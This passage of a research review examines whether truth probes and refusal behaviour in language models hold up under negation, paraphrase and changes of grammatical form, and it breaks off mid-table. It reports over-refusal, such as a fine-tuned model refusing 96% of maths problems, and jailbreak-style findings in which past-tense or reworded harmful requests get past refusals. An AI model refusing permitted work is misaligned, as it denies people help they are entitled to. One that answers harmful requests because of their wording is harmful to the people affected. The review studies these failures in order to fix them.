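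An invented example shows why the relative size of the two matters. Let the first number in a hidden state be the general part and the second the polarity-sensitive part. A true affirmed statement is at (1, k) and a true negated one at (1, −k), with the false statements at the opposite points. Training only on affirmed statements gives the direction (1, k) − (−1, −k) = (2, 2k), and a true negated statement then scores 2 − 2k²:

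| k | Direction from affirmed statements | Score of a true negated statement | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 4) | −6 | Every verdict is reversed |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 0 | No better than chance |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | 1.5 | Every verdict is right |

The general direction exists in all three rows, so even a completely reversed result doesn't show that it is missing. Bürger and colleagues found it by training on both kinds of statement. According to *Truth is Universal*, their detector classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and recognised a language model's lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

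The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested each probe on negated versions. From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

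Poulis and colleagues' measurements of the two directions fit the table. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. This ratio of nearly 4 roughly matches k = 2, because variance depends on the square of distance. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two shares were equal, which matches k = 1. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-direction pattern as a stage in the model's processing, not its final representation of truth.

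Whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Four types of probe gave similar results in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier probes failed because the models represented truth inconsistently, not because of flaws in the probes.

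Two features of their study weaken that conclusion. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which includes probes barely better than chance. They also tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced in the instruction-tuned version. Probing a later layer of the same model might have given better results.

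A change of context can disrupt a truth probe even when the statement stays the same. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each factual statement, the truth directions in many layers were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Directions found with differently worded questions were much closer to one another, so asking for a judgement seems to matter more than the exact wording of the question. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that a truth probe trained on both affirmed and negated statements can perform poorly in chat conversations.

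### Transfer to paraphrases

Paraphrase is a simpler test than negation of whether a probe depends on wording, because negation also reverses a statement's truth. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" derived from questions in their original wording. The direction had an AUC of at least 0.9997 in five models, but on paraphrases of 106 questions kept out of training, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

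Probe performance fell by about the same amount for every kind of paraphrase. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.59 after either word substitutions or changes of sentence structure, and 0.58 after translation into another language and back. Grammar doesn't seem to be the particular cause, because replacing words lowered the AUC as much as changing sentence structure did.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its probes for correct answers still reached an AUC of 0.93 on paraphrased answers to new questions. But these paraphrases only added an opening such as "Simply put" or "The answer is" to the original answer. The two studies are compatible if the probes still work when a few words are added but fail when the text is reworded. Neither study shows whether the models represent the paraphrases differently, because the researchers did not train new probes on them.

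### New probes for new wording

Haller and colleagues changed statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, using unusual word order, or translating them into French or Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each changed version. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and statements from four datasets, including True-False (Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple facts) and MMLU (a large set of exam questions, which Haller and colleagues turned into statements by adding an answer).

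They compared three ways of judging truth: a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token, a small neural network on the same hidden state, and the model's own answer. For the third, the model was given six examples and then had to choose between "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect". The score was the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity. For a text with N tokens, it is

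perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average negative logarithm is log 4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. In OLMo, whose training data are public, changed versions of True-False with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data (a correlation of −0.69).

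On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. As perplexity rose, the AUC fell. Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as the slope of a line through the results, where a more negative slope means a faster decline. These are the True-False slopes for some of the models:

| Model | Small neural network | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
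|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Llama 3.1 8B had steeper slopes on harder datasets. For the neural network, the slope was −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU. The decline on MMLU remained even when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions the model had originally answered correctly.

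The signs of the slopes are more informative than their sizes. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised, but a slope fully standardised within each model would equal the correlation and could not go below −1. A steep slope can therefore mean either a large drop in AUC or a small range of perplexity. If the AUC falls by 0.2 in two models, but perplexity rises by 40 in one and 20 in the other, the second slope is twice as steep. Larger models usually predict text better, so the steep slopes for Llama 3.1 70B may reflect a smaller range of perplexity rather than more fragile representations.

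Flat slopes are also ambiguous, because a method that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason. The linear probe on Gemma 3 4B had a slope of exactly zero on all four datasets, with no measurable error. That looks more like a probe that never learned the task than one that works with any wording.

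### Word order alone

The study's purest test of grammar is unusual word order. Software rearranged each statement to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have". The words stay nearly the same, so missing vocabulary can't explain a large effect.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the new probes separated true from false less well on the rearranged True-False statements. Haller and colleagues plot the decline without stating its size, but they report that it was proportional to the rise in perplexity, as it was for typos and stray punctuation. Word order therefore matters, but apparently no more than other changes that make a text equally unfamiliar to the model.

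The decline is evidence only about Yoda's word order, which a model has probably read far less often than passives, questions or noun phrases. It doesn't show that an ordinary change such as "They mocked her" to "She was mocked" would have the same effect.

Translation is an exception to the pattern. It barely raised perplexity but lowered the AUC more than expected from its perplexity. So unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, can't be the only reason the new probes did worse.

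### What a retrained probe can miss

Haller and colleagues' design answers the main objection to Wang and colleagues' results. In the invented example, the old direction (6, 2) fails on commands, but training a new probe on commands gives (0, 2). If new probes also do worse, the old direction's poor fit can't be the only cause. The decline is therefore evidence that truth becomes harder to read, but loss of the representation is only one of several possible explanations.

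Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements, and for every changed version the new probes read only the last token at that layer. A model might need more layers to process an unusual sentence, or store the result at another token. The choice of layer is especially important because Acevedo and colleagues found that the representations of paraphrases become similar only towards the central layers. Training new probes at every layer would show whether the information had disappeared or only moved.

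The models' answers give some reason to think that it moved. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was −1.53 for the neural network probe but only −0.37 for the model's answer. Both slopes use the same statements and perplexities, so the difference in range that complicates comparisons between models doesn't apply. The model apparently had access to information that the probe missed. But it also had six examples and an explicit question, which may have helped it work out something that was not yet in the hidden state. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed no such advantage.

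Some of the changes may have altered the meaning of the statements. A random typo in "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" could change the number and make the statement false while its label stayed "true". No probe could then recover the right answer. Rearranging the words is less likely to cause this problem, which is another reason to give that result more weight than the typo result.

A retrained probe can score well on negated statements even if "not" has no effect on the model's representation. Haller and colleagues found that negation left the AUC unchanged for both kinds of probe, and concluded that the representation of truth is robust to negation. But all the statements in the negated version contain a negation. If the model represented only whether Paris is in France, a new probe could still classify "Paris is not in France" correctly by reversing the sign, and the AUC would be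 just as high as before.

A probe that has to classify affirmed and negated statements together can't reverse its sign for the negated ones. Poulis and colleagues' transfer result is therefore better evidence that the middle layers combine "not" with the rest of the sentence, because their probe was trained without negated statements and so couldn't learn to do this. Haller and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 8B's own answers get worse after negation, which suggests that the model doesn't always use this information well.

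Even when a newly trained probe works, it shows only that the hidden state contains information about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, call a pattern a representation only if the model also uses it and the pattern could be wrong. Neither transferring a probe to new wording nor retraining it tests whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

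Haller and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B include two moral topics from MMLU. Statements from "moral disputes" had an original AUC of 0.74 and a slope of −0.44, one of the flatter slopes among the 57 topics. Statements from "moral scenarios" had a similar AUC, 0.72, but a much steeper slope of −1.29. Length is a more likely cause of the difference than moral content, because the scenarios averaged 63 words and the disputes 26. The six topics with the longest statements, including moral scenarios, European history and professional law, were all among the seven with the steepest slopes.

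## How training ties answers and refusals to sentence patterns

Many of the failed probes had learned a layout or a typical phrasing that happened to match the labels in their training examples. A language model also learns from examples, so patterns in its training data could shape its answers in the same way. To test this, researchers need to control the training data, or at least know what it contains.

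### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

Shaib and colleagues deliberately built a training set with such a pattern. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as a place's country or a work's genre, and gave each kind of fact its own part-of-speech template. In the country template, for example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples and measured how often the models supplied the right name at the end.

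The test had five conditions, which the paper illustrates with a question about Paris. In each, the researchers put a fact into either the template for its own kind of fact or a template for another kind. For instance, they put a city and its country into the template for genres.

| Condition | Paris example | 1B model, own template | 1B model, other template | 13B model, own template | 13B model, other template |
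|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent (random words, same template) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase (new template) | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

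With the exact training wording, the 1B model's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when the template belonged to another kind of fact, and the 13B model did no better. On paraphrases of a fact's own template, accuracy rose with model size, from 0.53 at 1B to 0.75 at 7B and 0.84 at 13B. But the 13B model scored only 0.50 on paraphrases of other templates.

The models clearly learned to associate wording patterns with kinds of fact. Shaib and colleagues also conclude that syntax can override meaning, but they deliberately kept their sentences vague, so there was little meaning to override. "A fundamental association" could be with a country, a river or a language, and the template was the main clue to which one the model should name. One model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province" instead of "Spain". The researchers counted this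 as an error, but the template came from sentences about what kind of thing something is, so the answer fits what the model learned in training.

The antonym result has a similar problem. The 13B model scored 0.93 with both synonyms and antonyms, but this may not mean that opposite meanings made no difference, because the antonyms didn't always reverse the meaning. In the antonym version of the country sentence, a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" with its country, and lacking a detachment is close to having a connection.

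The disfluent condition is the best test of grammar alone, because it keeps the sequence of grammatical categories and replaces the words at random. If the models had relied on that sequence, they should have done better with a fact's own template than with another one, but they didn't at any size. The country sentence and its synonym and antonym versions all contain "is", "to" and "a" in the same places, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". The models may therefore have learned a frame of small, common words instead of an abstract template.

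### Checks on models already in use

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. One task asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. On synonym versions of the tweet instructions, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 with "in-domain" templates to 0.48 with "cross-domain" templates, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 0.33. The researchers could confirm training on the data only for OLMo-2.

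These drops are weak evidence because of how the researchers sorted the templates. They called a template in-domain for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and cross-domain if the model answered wrongly. If a template confuses the model for reasons unrelated to grammar, the model will fail on the exact wording and usually on the synonym version too, which produces the same gap.

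OLMo-2's other scores don't fit the explanation well either. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on syntax should do well on antonym and disfluent instructions in its own domain, but OLMo-2 scored 0.46 on the antonym instructions and 0.15 on the disfluent ones.

### Why a predictive pattern is enough

A model can come to rely on form during training, much like the invented probe that missed harmful commands. Suppose it decides whether to refuse a request from this score:

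score = a × harm + b × form

The variable harm is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The variable form is 1 for one sentence pattern and −1 for another. In the training data, every harmful request has the first pattern and every harmless request has the second, so harm and form always have the same value. If the weights on harm and form both start at zero, training increases them equally.

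When a and b have both reached 2, a harmful request in the usual pattern scores 4, which the standard logistic function turns into a 98% probability of refusal. Almost no error remains, so the model has little left to learn from these examples. But a harmful request in the other pattern scores 2 − 2 = 0, which gives a 50% probability of refusal.

The outcome is worse if the network represents form with larger numbers than harm, as in the probe example. If form is 2 or −2, b grows twice as fast as a, so a harmful request in the other pattern scores a − 4a = −3a, and the model would usually comply. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) similarly argues that a model can reduce its training error during safety training by relying on formatting or trigger words instead of the intent of a request.

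Real training data contain such patterns by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces several of them in the public training data of Tülu 3, an open chat model from Ai2. The data included about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with answers that reject the false premise. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

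The researchers then trained new models with different amounts of this material. Removing the false-premise questions made the models deny fewer true facts, and so did adding similar questions with true premises. Changing the training data gives much stronger evidence about cause than finding a correlation in a finished model. But the pattern is a whole phrase that includes the word "invent", so the experiment doesn't isolate grammar.

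In another test, Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed, so the new style did not simply make the questions harder. Other learned links between a prompt's style and the model's answers appeared in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, strengthened some links and weakened others but generally did not remove them.

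Commercial models show similar quirks, although their training data aren't public. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They tried many versions of a similar question, 20 times each:

| Question | Share of replies that said "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5=7? | 100% |
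| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Could 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

"Is it correct that" and "Is it true that" have the same grammar but produced opposite answers, and adding brackets changed the answer even though the words stayed the same. Murray and colleagues found no clear syntactic pattern. So a model can be extremely sensitive to wording without being sensitive to grammar in particular.

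### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training often pairs harmful requests with refusals. These requests also contain harmless material, and the model may learn to refuse that too. To measure this, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original.

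The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, using a mix of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers:

| Harmless version | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other wording kept | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general request left | 2.0% | 45.4% |

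A close paraphrase barely lowered the refusal rate, while removing details lowered it substantially, so the content of the request mattered more than its phrasing in this experiment. But the paraphrases in the paper's example are all commands, such as "Explain" and "Describe", so they don't show how changing the grammatical mood would affect refusals.

Some of the refusals may also have had little to do with the harmful training requests. In another comparison, a model trained with about 22,000 ordinary requests as its harmless data refused 96% of school maths problems. A model trained with 248 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones refused 1%. Maths problems share little content with harmful requests, so the first model must have learned to refuse very broadly.

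The wording of the refusals in the training data also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on one stock refusal sentence with training on 15 variants, followed by the same reasons in both cases. The variants made models more willing to answer harmless requests that sounded harmful. Training on the reasons alone worked even better, so repeating a stock phrase was only part of the problem.

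### Refusals and grammatical form

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) found that refusal training in 2024 models did not always carry over to requests in the past tense, and that adding past-tense examples to the training data helped.

In a newer study, *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) varied the mood, tense and voice of requests. They put 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics into eight grammatical forms and tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model refused harmful requests less reliably in at least one form. In each model's worst form, the failure rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for the original requests.

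These figures count a failure if any of ten attempts produced a harmful answer, which magnifies small changes. If the failure rate per attempt rises from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts rises from about 10% to 65%. For a smaller model that the researchers studied more closely, the worst-case increase was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 points, which is still large, when the model always chose its most probable next word.

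Some rewordings may have changed the request itself, but Klerings and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if a classifier labeled it both compliant and harmful. On 120 answers, the classifier's labels matched human labels about 92% of the time.

They then checked whether the models' hidden states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier, built from hidden states for requests in the original form, separated the two with about 70% accuracy in every form. The models therefore seem to have had similar information about harm whether or not they refused. However, 70% is only moderately better than the 50% expected by chance, and each test used only about 60 requests, so modest differences between forms could have been missed. The classifier also averaged over all tokens and layers, so the information may have been present in the network but not at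 the point that determined the reply.

Klerings and colleagues found that three public post-training datasets were heavily skewed towards one grammatical mood. Training with more varied syntax reduced the worst-case failure rate from 85% to 8%, which supports their view that the data caused much of the problem. But sentence form was not the only factor, since the usual form by itself did not make a model refuse everyday harmless requests.

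### The information behind a refusal

If a model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse, its refusals may depend on only part of what it represents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3 7B with 42 pairs of similar requests. A typical pair has a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help managing them honestly.

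Reblitz-Richardson used activation patching between the two requests in each pair, but copied activity only along a limited number of directions associated with moral content. Two scores at the last token before the reply recorded the effect. One measured the model's tendency to refuse, and the other its tendency to judge something morally wrong. For k directions, each effect becomes a share:

share(k) = change from copying k moral directions / change from copying everything

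| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three. A single direction for harm, built from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, gave a refusal share of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm and uses little of the broader moral content available to the model.

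With 42 pairs, the evidence for a difference between refusal and judgement is uncertain. The study's overall estimate of the gap is 0.21, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). The flat refusal curve appeared in both batches of pairs, which makes the pattern more credible. But the harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, so most of the information that influences refusal remains unidentified. The refusal score is also an internal measurement, and changes in it may not lead to actual refusals, since OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a related test.

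Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, compared with 0.59 for harm alone, so its refusals seem to depend on moral content beyond harm. In Qwen2.5 7B, they carried 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not determine whether Qwen's refusals depend on moral content as broadly as its judgements do.

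The two requests in a pair have the same sentence frame, so these experiments can't show whether grammar affects refusal. In a separate check, directions built to distinguish moral from neutral texts were about as accurate on paraphrases as on the originals: 68% against 67% for short stories, 97% for both versions of fables, and 76% against 70% for everyday moral situations. This suggests that the moral directions don't depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase can keep much of the moral vocabulary, and the check didn't isolate changes in grammar.

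### Refusal consistency in newer models

Refusals, like moral verdicts, can change without any rewording of the prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites evidence that models often alternate between refusing and answering the same harmful prompt.

Testing more variants of a prompt also raises the chance that at least one will get past refusal. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of altered prompts, yet about a third of the original prompts had at least one variant that got past refusal. Both figures could occur even if no wording were especially weak. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of getting past refusal, at least one of eight variants would do so about 34% of the time. However, the study found that failures were unevenly spread, so chance is unlikely to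 explain all of them.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested nine models on about 10,000 harmless prompts grouped into sets of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals severely contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

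The cutoff for severe refusals exaggerates that contrast. Each refusal gets a score, and those above 0.75 count as severe. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, so the cutoff turns a moderate difference into a hundredfold one. The score also rises when a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours differ more in their token vectors or perplexities, so a high score could mean that the prompts were less alike, which would make the contradiction milder.

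*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports on the behavioural consistency of later models, which was 87% to 89% for Claude models and 75% for GPT-5.2. A single consistency figure doesn't show how much of the variation comes from grammar.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that refusal behaviour differs less within model families than between them, even across generations and sizes, and attributes this mainly to post-training. Models in a family often have similar pretraining data too, so that explanation isn't certain. Behaviour can also change quickly within one company's models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for prohibited cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques and says it also repeats tests for weaknesses found earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very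 rarely refuse harmless prompts.

These overall rates can hide differences between grammatical forms. If a model refused every harmful command and 80% of harmful questions, its overall refusal rate would be 90% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 98% on a test where nine in ten requests were commands.

### From behaviour to values

Experiments by Murray and colleagues and by Klerings and colleagues show that training data can tie a model's behaviour to the form of a prompt. They don't show that the model's representation of cruelty or fairness also depends on form, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

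A few hundred similar examples can be enough to teach a model a habit in post-training, as happened with the invention questions. In pretraining data, by contrast, cruelty appears in statements, questions, noun phrases and stories. No single form predicts it reliably, so training should give more weight to whatever these texts have in common, though that could still be vocabulary rather than meaning.

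Reblitz-Richardson's measurements suggest that moral content and refusal develop at different stages. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, OLMo-3's moral directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with those at the end of pretraining. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its closest counterpart before post-training. Refusal therefore seems to come mostly from post-training, where narrow datasets can have a large influence. But post-training also changed the moral directions, whose cosine similarity with their pretrained versions fell to 0.76. The study did not test whether that change depended on grammar.

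A direct test could adapt Shaib and colleagues' design to moral judgements. Researchers could fine-tune a model on examples where wrong acts always appear as noun phrases, such as "her theft of the money", and acceptable acts always appear as full sentences, such as "she returned the money". Before and after fine-tuning, they would train a probe for wrongdoing on balanced examples in one form and test it on the other. If the model's verdicts came to depend on form but the probe still worked across forms, fine-tuning would have changed how the model answers more than how it represents wrongdoing. If the probe also stopped working across forms, the representation would probably have become more dependent on grammar.

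## Building probes and safety features that hold under rewording

A probe for wrongdoing should give similar scores to "She abused the patient" and "her abuse of the patient". To check this, a researcher needs test sentences whose grammatical form doesn't predict whether they describe wrongdoing. The simplest way to get them is to write each meaning in every form.

### A crossed test

This example covers abuse, its opposite and a neutral control, each in six forms:

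| Form | Abuse | Support | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | She abused the patient | She supported the patient | She talked to the patient |
| Adjective | She was abusive to the patient | She was supportive of the patient | She was talkative with the patient |
| Report | He says she abused the patient | He says she supported the patient | He says she talked to the patient |
| Noun | Her abuse of the patient | Her support of the patient | Her talk with the patient |
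| Question | Did she abuse the patient? | Did she support the patient? | Did she talk to the patient? |
| Command | Abuse the patient | Support the patient | Talk to the patient |

Comparing abuse with its opposite, support, and with a neutral control, talking, catches different mistakes. A probe that responds to any emotionally charged topic would give abuse and support similar scores. A probe that detects only the absence of support would separate abuse from support but not from talking.

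The probe's task here is to identify the sentence's topic. It can't be to decide whether abuse took place, because the question and the command don't contain that information.

One act isn't enough, because "abuse" is both a noun and a verb, and a probe could succeed across forms by recognising the word. The researcher could write the same table for 20 acts, train the probe on 16 of them in five forms, and test it on the other four acts in the sixth form. Repeating this with each form held out in turn gives six results. Splitting the sentences at random would put every form in the training data, so it wouldn't test whether the probe works on a new form.

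The probe has to beat a classifier that uses only the text, as well as the random-label control used to measure selectivity. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes in four model families had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on one collection of safe and unsafe requests, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a collection by other writers, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so the lead for one model was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

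### Reading the scores

Suppose a probe gives these average scores, which are invented:

| Form | Abuse | Support | Neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 8 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adjective | 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Report | 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Noun | 3 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Question | 3 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Command | 0 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The scores split into parts in the same way as Houghton and colleagues' noun and verb averages. The overall mean is 0, abuse adds 4 and commands subtract 2, so "Abuse the patient" should score 2. It actually scores 0, which leaves an interaction of −2. Squaring each part and adding up the squares over all 18 cells gives its share of the variation:

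- value: 6 × (4² + 3² + 1²) = 156, or 76%
- form: 3 × (2² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 2²) = 36, or 18%
- interaction: 12, or 6%

This probe has a serious gap, although it looks good. With a threshold of 1, it flags abuse in five forms but misses the command. Lowering the threshold to just below 0 catches the command but also flags three neutral sentences. The researcher should therefore report the result for the worst form as well as the shares.

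| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Value dominates | One threshold works for most forms | Check the worst form |
| Form is large, interaction small | The probe ranks meanings correctly within each form, but a common threshold fails | Retrain on balanced forms, or set a threshold for each form |
| Interaction is large | The probe's response to the value depends on the form | Train a new probe on the failing form to see whether the information is there |
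| All are small compared with the spread within cells | The probe barely detects the value | Try other layers or tokens |

If each cell has few sentences, random differences between the cell averages will look like an interaction. Splitting the acts into two halves and computing the interaction in each helps detect this, because a real effect should appear in both.

### More varied training data

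In Klerings and colleagues' experiment, training the model on more varied syntax made its refusals much more reliable. Changing only a probe's training data leaves the model itself unchanged, so it may help much less.

*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compared harm probes trained on English with probes trained on many languages, using prompts that mix languages. The multilingual probes did better in 19 of 40 combinations of model family and language and worse in 21. Their AUCs were between 0.36 and 0.56, close to chance or below it. With 100 prompts per combination, an AUC near 0.5 varies by about 0.06 through chance alone, so many of the individual differences mean little. Some of the errors may also be in the labels, which came from another model, Llama Guard 3 8B. Still, these results show no sign that adding languages solved the problem.

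For answers to ordinary questions, *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on paraphrases made small models about as consistent as much larger ones. It measures consistency by how much accuracy varies between wordings, which can miss changes in individual answers. A model that gets 80% right with each of two wordings shows no variation, even if it got different questions right each time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that average accuracy stays fairly steady under paraphrase while individual answers change. It suggests having the model paraphrase the question itself and combine the answers.

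### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training rewards a model for responding the same way to different versions of an input. It needs no human label for each example, but a model can satisfy it trivially. A safety classifier that gives every text a score of 0.9 is perfectly consistent and useless. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a second term to the training loss:

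loss = inconsistency between paraphrases + λ × error on known answers

The number λ sets how much accuracy counts.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) applied consistency training to six guard models, which read a chatbot's reply and estimate the probability that it is safe. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. For each set of paraphrases, the researchers chose one target score and trained the guard to move every paraphrase's score towards it.

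With the average score as the target, far fewer labels changed, but largely because scores moved towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a target that depends on how the scores are spread. For example, if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores.

| Guard model | Label flips before | Label flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
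|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% | 25% | 72% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% | 18% | 69% | 72% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 28% | 9% | 81% | 83% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28% | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% | 16% | 48% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35% | 7% | 48% | 49% |

A flip means that at least one paraphrase changed the label. The flip rates are simple averages over three groups of replies: confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. In the confidently safe group, fewer than 1% of replies flipped even before training, so nearly all the improvement comes from the other two groups. ShieldGemma 2B became the most consistent of the six models but still got about half of its answers wrong.

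The gains carried over only partly to writing styles not seen in training. Flips fell for confidently unsafe replies in all six models, but rose for confidently safe replies in three. In Granite Guardian 8B, flips for confidently safe replies rose from 19% to 27%.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training on Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller models. One trains the model to answer an altered prompt the way it already answers the original. The other trains the model's hidden states for the two prompts to match. The altered prompts add misleading text around a request, so the results are only indirect evidence about changes of grammar.

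Training on answers worked better for harmful requests. On one test, the share of altered prompts that got a harmful answer from Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also became noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two tests of each kind, the methods compare as follows:

| Trained to match | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
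|---|---|---|
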